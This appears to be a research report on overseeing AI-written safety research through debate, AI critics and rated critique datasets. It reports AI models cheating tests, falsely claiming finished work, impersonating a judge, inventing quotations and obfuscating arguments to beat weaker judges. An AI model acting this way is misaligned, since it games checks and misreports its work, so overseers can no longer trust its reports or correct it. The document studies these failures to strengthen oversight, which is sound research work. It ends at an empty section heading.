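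Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that this encourages overgeneralization, because raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged one. The study of generics gives this idea mixed support. Few participants chose the bare generic as the best way to report a result, but participants rated hedged conclusions less credible and were less inclined to read more about them or share them. Raters who see an answer without its source also can't tell when it leaves out a condition.

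Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that the errors left in AI-written research will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the system learns to avoid errors the judges notice. Training does nothing to discourage the errors they miss, and may even reward them.

Some invented numbers show how this could mislead an overseer. Suppose that an AI system's reports contain 100 errors before training. Fifty are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other fifty are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. Reviewers therefore catch 50 errors out of 100. Now suppose that training eliminates 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which leaves 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors. Reviewers catch

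0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9

of the remaining 50, or 18%. An overseer who still believes that review catches half of all errors would see 9 and estimate that there were 18 in total.

In this example, training has made the reports better, because the number of errors that get past reviewers has fallen from 50 to 41. The selection of errors alone therefore makes a clean review weaker evidence of quality than it used to be, but it doesn't imply that more errors go undetected. The number of undetected errors would rise only if training also created new subtle ones, for instance by teaching the system to write more persuasively about weak results. Bowkis and colleagues think that optimization pressure could make errors increasingly hard to spot. They conclude that AI-written research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research.

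They expect other features of AI-written research to make review harder. AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would, which reviewers won't think to look for. For example, an AI system writing a test for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden goal, might put the word "scheming" in the test file's name and so reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested. AI systems can also produce far more research than people can, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece.

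The evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite from current systems is narrower than their prediction that errors concentrate where reviewers fail to look. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These results show that AI systems sometimes present failed work as a success, but they don't confirm the prediction, because the evaluators caught these errors. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch.

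Testing the prediction requires tasks with a known answer that the reviewer can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that experts can judge but other people can't, or finished research that appeared too late to be in an AI system's training data. They also propose that one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

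### Sound studies and an overconfident conclusion

Sound studies can also add up to an overconfident safety assessment if they share a doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of what drives AI behaviour.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, and ten of them reduce the odds to

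(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4096

or about 0.024%. Now suppose that the overseer still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability of scheming stays at 20%. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 0.024% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

which is about eighty times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. A single study that tested the theory could help much more.

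The overseer may not know what the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues list several sources of correlation: the AI systems that wrote the papers may share training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the research may share methods and concepts. Checking the papers two at a time can miss a connection among three or more. Suppose someone tosses two coins, then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

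Some evidence suggests that AI systems tend to notice the same limitations in a paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with specialists in appraising research on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the specialists usually named different, complementary ones. Adding a second language model to a review may therefore reveal fewer new limitations than adding a second specialist. The study covered only one field and one kind of task, appraising papers rather than conducting research. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect correlated uncertainty in safety research by AI systems, but they do not measure it.

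They mention a technique from safety engineering in which an assessor draws a network of the dependencies between pieces of evidence and calculates with it. This would make the assumption of independence explicit, although the network can only include dependencies the assessor has thought of. An overseer could also ask for a few decisive studies instead of a hundred, since it is easier to find what a few studies share. The overseer would then have to trust whoever selected them, which in a largely automated research programme would probably be an AI system.

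## Debate between AI systems

An overseer who can't check an AI system's argument could have another AI system attack it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his co-authors hoped that honesty would have the advantage, because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. To catch a level shift, the opponent would have to point out the missing premise that the model applies, and the judge would have to decide correctly whether it does.

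### How a debate works

In outline, a debate has five steps:

1. One AI system, the proposer, answers the question.
2. The other, the opponent, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The proposer breaks its case into smaller claims, and the opponent chooses one to dispute.
4. The proposer breaks up that claim in turn, and this continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.
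5. The judge rules on that one claim, which decides the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the calculation through the function, and the opponent disputes a single step that relies on a library (a package of ready-made code). The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version, without needing to understand the whole change.

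This can save the judge a great deal of work. If each claim is broken into five smaller ones, and this is done four times, the argument contains 5⁴ = 625 claims at the lowest level, and the judge rules on only one of them. An opponent that can recognize a false claim at each level will lead the debate to a false one at the bottom. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares this to Go in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A single game follows one path through an enormous tree of possible moves, but it is still evidence of who plays better.

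Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can use debates between AI systems to settle much harder problems than the judge could solve alone. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later work has tried to relax.

### The three reviewers in a debate

Suppose the question is whether the company's three AI reviewers together miss only 0.1% of serious errors. The proposer repeats the report's argument. The opponent would lose if it attacked the multiplication, so it objects that multiplying is only valid if the reviewers' misses are independent, and that the report gives no evidence of this. The judge now has to rule on a claim about the reviewers instead of checking arithmetic. This is progress because the opponent has supplied a premise that the report left out.

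The new claim is harder to check than a library's version. The proposer may reply that the reviewers come from three developers and never see one another's comments. The opponent must then explain why reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, and the judge must follow the explanation.

Suppose the company has tested all three reviewers on the same 100 known errors. If their misses are independent, there is about a 10% chance that any error gets past all three. With the 5% blind spot, about five errors would get past them, and the chance of none is below 1%. The judge could therefore count the errors that all three missed to see which case is more likely. But the opponent can then ask whether the known errors resemble the ones that usually come in, which is another applicability premise. Each round makes the question more specific, but the judge still needs knowledge of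 the target to answer it.

Whether debate exposes a level shift also depends on the question the two systems debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge had to rule on whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Under that rule, a proposer whose argument contained a level shift should still win if its conclusion happened to be true. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning can no longer trust the proposer's answer and may have to work out the correct one independently. In the reviewers' case, the 0.1% lacks support because a premise is missing, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%. An overseer worried about level shifts should therefore ask the systems to debate whether the report supports its conclusion.

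Breaking an argument into parts can even hide a level shift. UK AISI warns that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. Here the proposer could split its case into "the reviewers are independent" and "independent reviewers' miss rates multiply". If the opponent disputes the first claim, the judge learns that the reviewers work separately and may accept it. If the opponent disputes the second, the judge finds the rule in a statistics textbook. A judge who sees only one of the claims can't notice that "independent" means something different in the other. Some protocols, but not all, include cross-examination, which penalizes a debater for such inconsistencies.

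### When both debaters make the same assumption

An opponent can only point out a premise that it thinks of, and both debaters are often the same language model. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, data and training processes among the reasons to expect AI systems' outputs to be more correlated than people's. If the proposer assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, the opponent may assume it too. They would then argue over whether each reviewer misses 10% or 11% of errors, and the judge might conclude that the rest of the report was correct.

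Giving the opponent a different role helps. During Kenton and colleagues' training, the opponent learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped and claims it had not justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. This is encouraging because a level shift is a skipped step. But the opponent also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. Serious objections and quibbles can look alike. "You haven't shown that the misses are independent" has the same form as "You haven't shown that the reviewers read the footnotes." Every argument leaves some assumptions unstated, so an opponent trained to win can always find one to object to, and the judge has to identify which assumptions could change the conclusion.

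### Flaws that neither side can locate

A dishonest proposer can also win with an argument so long and complex that nobody can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in their post *Debate update*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in the debate experiments that led to the post.

The standard example uses a very large number x that is the product of two secret primes. The proposer claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent picks a range, the proposer divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. A quick test shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors. Both debaters can therefore know that some claim is false, but finding it requires factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient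 way to do that on an ordinary computer.

The flaw in the three-reviewers argument is in one place, so it isn't obfuscated in this sense. A long safety report could be different. Suppose that it applies its models slightly beyond the tested range in 200 places, that each of these extrapolations has a 99% chance of being sound, and that they fail independently. The chance that all of them are sound is

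0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

so the argument probably fails somewhere. But an opponent that can't tell the extrapolations apart has to pick one, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and commits to whether the number is too high or too low. The two systems repeat these steps on that subclaim, and a human decides the last round. If the prover chose the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

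In the safety report, the estimator would give each extrapolation a probability of 99% and the whole argument 13%. (A real debate would spread the extrapolations over several levels, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level.) To win, the prover has to find a probability that is badly wrong, so the estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. If the prover can't tell which extrapolations fail, it will probably pick a sound one, where the estimator is off by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

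The protocol makes life harder for honest provers, because an estimator can defeat a delicate but correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, the argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being judged wrongly, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most

ρ × δ

for some small number ρ. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority. If someone discards a random quarter of them, δ is 1/4 and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all of ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a single failure at random changes each subclaim with a probability of only 1/10 and always defeats the conclusion.

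The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. An honest prover with a less stable argument therefore gets a much weaker signal that it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true conclusions, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They revised the definition of stability in July 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

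A level shift could still go undetected, because the proof assumes a reliable rule for deriving the original claim from the subclaims. Suppose the subclaims are "each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors" and "0.1 cubed is 0.001", and the rule accepts these as establishing the 0.1% figure. The estimator has to give both subclaims a probability near 100%, because both are true. If it knew about the blind spot and gave the conclusion only 10%, a prover that ignored the blind spot could point to the mismatch and win. To prevent this, the rule has to require independence as a further subclaim, so someone still has to notice that the argument needs it.

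### Judges who err in the same direction

Even if the opponent names the right premise, the judge may judge it incorrectly. UK AISI expects judges' random mistakes to cancel out over many rounds of training. It is more concerned about systematic mistakes, which reward the same bad argument every time.

Judges may well make systematic mistakes about applicability. In Peters and colleagues' study of how people read research findings, laypeople consistently thought that results applied more widely than experts did. Proposers' evidence can also push every judge the same way. For example, most people who hear that three reviewers come from different developers will think their errors are more likely to be independent. Asking more judges of the same kind would then make the overseer more confident without making the verdict more accurate.

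Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving suggest a partial remedy in UK AISI's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The opponent may choose a rule that rejects up to a fraction ε of all questions, and can replace the judge's answer to any rejected question with any answer it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of questions.

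To stop the opponent from changing its rule during the debate, Hilton and Irving would freeze a copy of the opponent and reset the copy before asking it about each question. They would also test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. They note that the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

The protection depends on which questions count towards ε. Judges might answer most ordinary questions correctly but get most of the questions that arise in debates wrong. Suppose that 10% of ordinary questions are about applicability, and that judges get a fifth of those wrong and everything else right. Their error rate is then 2% overall, but it rises to 20% if debates always end on a question about applicability. It could be higher if a dishonest proposer learned which of these questions judges get wrong. Hilton and Irving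 describe this danger. Developers can observe which questions their trained debaters produce, but they still have to assume that judges answer most of those correctly.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that developers could sometimes compare a judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. The other was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then reduce it a little. The person who suggested this admitted that it "isn't amazing". It would base ε on whether debates still produce useful work, which doesn't guarantee that judges are accurate enough.

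The same commenter suspected that the rule might protect judges too much. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program will ever stop running, and the opponent chooses its rule after seeing this question. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so the opponent could overrule all of them. Similarly, questions about the company's three reviewers are a tiny share of everything people ask judges, so the proposer could lose even with excellent evidence of independence.

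### Irving and Dai on the limits of theories

Debaters might instead show that a theory doesn't settle the question at hand. Irving and the computer scientist Wei Dai discussed this in the comments on UK AISI's safety case sketch. Dai worried that debates would confront judges with kinds of questions they had never considered. People can sometimes handle such questions by philosophical reasoning, but this is slow, and they may accept bad arguments and be hard to talk out of them later.

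Irving suggested using formal theories in place of human judgement where possible. Dai objected that formal theories of philosophical subjects, such as decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose), tend to turn out flawed. Irving answered that Newtonian physics is also wrong but works across a large domain. Dai replied that we can see that our philosophical theories fail on some questions, but "can't formally characterize the domain in which they are right". He thought it would be disastrous to build an AI system with debate and use Newtonian physics to answer all its physics questions.

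Irving then made his case more precise by supposing that people know theory A, and that AI systems have discovered a better theory, B, which people can't understand. People may still know the energies and distances at which they have tested A. Debaters could then argue that a question falls outside this tested range, which should be easier for a judge to assess than theory B. The overseers would leave the question unanswered. Irving conceded that this limits what people can gain from AI and only works if they can manage without the answers. Dai responded that the situation in decision theory is "way more confusing than this".

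Irving's suggestion works well for the three reviewers. The opponent only has to show that nobody has measured how often these reviewers miss the same errors, which a judge can check without knowing the true miss rate. Dai's objection is stronger when nobody knows which differences matter. For example, chemists couldn't tell from the tested range of fat solubility that allyl alcohol is so poisonous to fish. In decision theory, people don't even agree on how to measure the distance between a new case and the familiar ones.

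A debate also needs a way to end without a winner when the right verdict is that the question remains open. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, and the results were no better than training without an opponent. This may be only weak evidence against allowing draws, since the trials used mathematics problems that all had definite answers.

### Experiments with human judges

The main recent experiments tested whether judges could recognize false statements or wrong answers. None deliberately included level shifts, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether judges can recognize a model used outside its domain.

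Carro and colleagues tested debate and related methods with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

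With debate, the share of judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned statement, true or false, and the judge can ask it questions. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%. With 92 judges, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. They also started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave them more room to improve. Combining judges' answers appeared more effective. Carro and colleagues reanalysed the individual answers as if small groups had voted. With more weight given to confident judges, the accuracy of these hypothetical votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%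 after it.

Confident judges were more often correct in this experiment. Of the judges who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore send cases where the judge is unsure to someone else.

In other conditions, people can become more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 106 people 48 difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, an AI system released in 2023, and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

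The people with this extra help got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. After their research, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

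The same habit would be a serious problem with level shifts. A person who researched the three-reviewers report would find that the multiplication rule is standard and that the reviewers do come from different developers. Unless the person thought to look for shared errors, nothing they found would contradict the 0.1%. An opponent in a debate could point out that the reviewers might share errors. GPT-4's research questions often missed the relevant problem. When GPT-4 had got an answer wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right one.

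Recchia and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older AI system. Participants who could talk to the system got 69% of questions right. Those who also read a short AI-written argument for each of the two answers got 73%, and the system alone got 75%. These debates had only one turn, so neither side could answer the other. The experiment provides little evidence about longer debates, but it shows why researchers should compare any method of oversight with simply trusting the AI system.

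### Experiments with AI judges

Companies will probably want AI systems to judge many of these debates, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced human judges with AI systems. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better AI systems probably knew many of the facts already, so the debates could add little.

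Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to adopt the majority view when they discussed a case. Carro and colleagues had instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of three, a lone judge gave way 26% of the time if it started from the true belief and 18% of the time if it started from the false one. In panels of different AI systems with varied personas, the pattern reversed. If most judges on a panel of similar judges share a false assumption about when a model applies, discussion could therefore lead the one correct judge to give way.

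*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when an opponent helps an AI judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger AI system proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker system judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without an opponent. The table shows how much the opponent changed the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

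| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes were not statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones.

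Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the opponent was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the opponent's objections. In the other two pairings, the opponent had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objection as testimony without checking it. These differences plausibly explain the results, but with only five pairings, the explanation needs further testing.

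The second condition is a particular concern for level shifts. When an opponent claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input. But if the opponent claims that three reviewers share a blind spot, the judge can't check this by rereading the report. The judge would need outside evidence, and without it might have to treat the objection as testimony.

In this experiment, a single objection from the opponent provided most of the benefit and used fewer resources than a full debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Naming a missing premise may also take only one turn, but a longer exchange could still help a judge decide whether the premise is true.

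### Training debaters and hacking the judge

The experiments by Carro, Elasky and Recchia used AI systems as their developers had released them. But a system rewarded during training for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking.

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers to measure progress but not to give rewards. Without an opponent, the system soon began to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training.

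Accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with an opponent, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Debate still rewarded hacking the judge, and without restrictions the opponent did so rather than the proposer. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge favoured, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 50–150 words, but they think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default without such measures. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the opponent often invented quotations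 and bluffed. Letting the proposer reply to the objection made this weaker judge more reliable.

Word limits could also hide some level shifts. An opponent can explain the missing independence premise in 50 words, but might need several pages to show that experiments on small AI systems are a poor guide to large ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit prevents opponents from explaining subtle errors in depth.

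Other researchers doubt that better incentives will be enough. A commenter on UK AISI's safety case sketch expected two highly capable debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war" over the judge. A co-author of the sketch replied that breaking up arguments should favour honesty, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in theoretical work that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with varied members might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues' own results with mixed panels give some support to using varied juries, but the debaters in those experiments weren't trained to exploit the jury.

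An opponent may also detect a mistake but fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the opponent. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. An AI system that detects that a model doesn't apply could likewise struggle to persuade an overseer who finds the model convincing.

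## AI critics that look for flaws

An AI critic is a language model trained or prompted to find flaws in an argument. It acts like the opponent in a debate, but usually nobody replies to its objections, and the overseer decides what to do with them. This takes less computation than a debate and may be nearly as effective, since a single objection provided most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

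### How a critic works

A critic receives a question and an answer to it, sometimes with the data behind the answer or a ledger of its claims. It returns a written critique, often with a verdict on whether the answer is acceptable. The overseer can read the critique before deciding, send it to the writer for a revision, or use the verdicts to choose which of many reports to read closely. Developers also use critiques to train the system that wrote the answers.

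In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist.

More recent work has focused on what to reward. *Critique-RL* (2025) has one AI system answer a question, a critic comment on the answer, and the first system revise it. When the critic was rewarded only for better revisions, it gave more helpful feedback but did not learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well, and training could collapse. *Critique-RL* therefore first trains the critic to assess answers accurately, then to give useful feedback. An overseer needs a critic with both skills, because one that has helpful suggestions for every report can't show which reports are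 wrong.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a critic that is weaker than the system it criticizes. The stronger system revises its answer after reading the critique. The critique goes into the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful as guidance. The second condition is necessary because a strong system may fix its own mistake after reading an unrelated critique.

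The first check requires questions with known answers, and it could discard good critiques of level shifts. Suppose a company's three AI reviewers happen to err almost independently, so the 0.1% in the report is correct even though the report contains no evidence for it. A critic points out the missing evidence, and the writer replaces 0.1% with "somewhere between zero and 10%". A check against the true figure would probably rate the new answer as worse, even though the original precision was unjustified.

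### Objecting to an idealization

A critic can always object that a model's assumptions are unrealistic, because every model contains idealizations. That objection is usually worthless, since a false assumption may be harmless, as even critics of Milton Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions accept. A useful critic names the assumption, gives evidence that it fails in this case, and shows that this changes the conclusion.

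A poor critique of the three-reviewers argument might read:

> The analysis assumes that the reviewers are statistically independent. Real AI systems may not be, so readers should interpret the 0.1% figure with caution.

This paragraph names the right assumption and contains no false statements. But someone could write the same thing about three reviewers whose errors really were independent, and the overseer can't tell from "with caution" whether the true figure might be 0.11% or 5%.

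Now suppose that the critic can also see the results of a test in which all three reviewers looked for the same 100 known errors. A good critique might read:

The 0.1% figure is correct only if the reviewers' misses are close to independent. In the company's test, all three reviewers missed five of the 100 errors. If their misses were independent, the chance of five or more such errors would be below one in ten million. Based on the test, the estimated share of errors that all three miss is about 5%, with a 95% interval that starts at 1.6%, sixteen times the report's figure. The report's conclusion is wrong unless the test errors were much harder to spot than the usual ones.

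The last sentence also gives the report's author a fair way to reply.

Often there is no such test, and the critic can't show that the assumption fails. But it can still work out how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the decision. Suppose the company is willing to let 1% of serious errors through. If each reviewer misses 10%, all three will miss more than 1% once a shared blind spot covers a little over 0.9% of serious errors. The company can check for this by testing the reviewers on 300 representative errors. If none gets past all three, it can be about 95% confident that they jointly miss less than 1% of serious errors.

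Asking whether the conclusion changes would also stop a critic from objecting to sound arguments, such as one that applies the small-angle formula to a pendulum swinging only a few degrees.

### A dataset of rated critiques

To build better critics, developers need a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. This is hard when the question has no agreed answer, as in much of philosophy and some of AI safety. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about the conclusion. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs texts that defend a position with critiques of them. The first version had 951 critiques, about half written by language models. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and up to five other people rated some.

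The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
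| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one problem |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength |

Centrality times strength estimates how far the critique refutes the position. If the product is 0.25, a reader who fully believed the position should become about a quarter less confident in it. Raters often can't separate the two factors. For example, a critique might show that a voting system fails to meet an unimportant criterion. A rater could treat this as a weak attack on the voting system or a strong attack on a minor claim about it, but the product should be the same either way.

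The rubric works well on the two critiques of the three-reviewers argument. Both attack the assumption of independence, which the 0.1% figure depends on, so both have high centrality. The poor critique would get a strength near zero, because critiques get little credit for calling a claim unjustified without explaining why, unless the claim is obviously suspect. The good one should score close to 1.

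Cooper and colleagues measured agreement by having four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. They combined the errors across the dimensions into one number, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The raters' first scores differed from the group's eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only in response to an argument, and the differences fell to between 0.06 and 0.07. GPT-5, the best AI system tested, was off by 0.17. Most of the raters' large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail from a critique, and three were still large at the end.

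An AI system may be able to score well on LMCA without understanding the arguments. The language models' critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a system could improve its score somewhat by recognizing the writing style.

None of the seven dimensions measures whether a position goes beyond what its argument covers. One of the rubric's examples involves a related error. The position is that perfect memory makes AI agents "potentially very dangerous", and the critique is that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous. The critique gets a very low centrality score because it attacks a stronger claim than the original. The rubric thus penalizes critics who exaggerate an argument's scope, but it doesn't reward critics for noticing that the argument's author exaggerated it.

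Other rules could lead raters to undervalue a critique of a level shift. The rubric lowers a critique's strength if a minor and obvious change to the position would avoid it. The three-reviewers report could avoid the objection by adding "if the misses are independent". A rater might treat this as a minor change and not notice that the conclusion is no longer about the company's reviewers.

The rubric also gives more weight to critiques that argue a claim is false than to critiques that only point out a lack of support for it. This makes sense for estimating whether the position is true. But an overseer has to decide whether to rely on the report, and if there is no evidence that the reviewers err independently, the overseer has a good reason not to, even if nobody can show that the reviewers share errors.

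### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three people gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and would be just as true if Bertie had no obligation to marry anyone. A better critique was of the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three people scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

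Claude Opus 4, an AI system released in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 and described it as a "focused, devastating critique". It identified the first premise as describing a belief, but concluded that the belief's content brought in the "ought" anyway. Cooper and colleagues list this among its largest mistakes on the dataset and consider it a fairly typical failure, in which the system reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Showing AI systems worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

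The argument is structured much like an argument from a model. Neither "Aunt Dahlia believes P" nor "P holds in the model" establishes P without a connecting premise, either that her beliefs are true or that the model is adequate and covers this case. Opus 4 accepted an objection to the content of the belief when the problem was in the connecting premise. A critic would make a similar mistake if it looked for the flaw in the three-reviewers report by checking the multiplication. Aunt Dahlia's argument at least includes its connecting premise, whereas a report with a level shift leaves it out.

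### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

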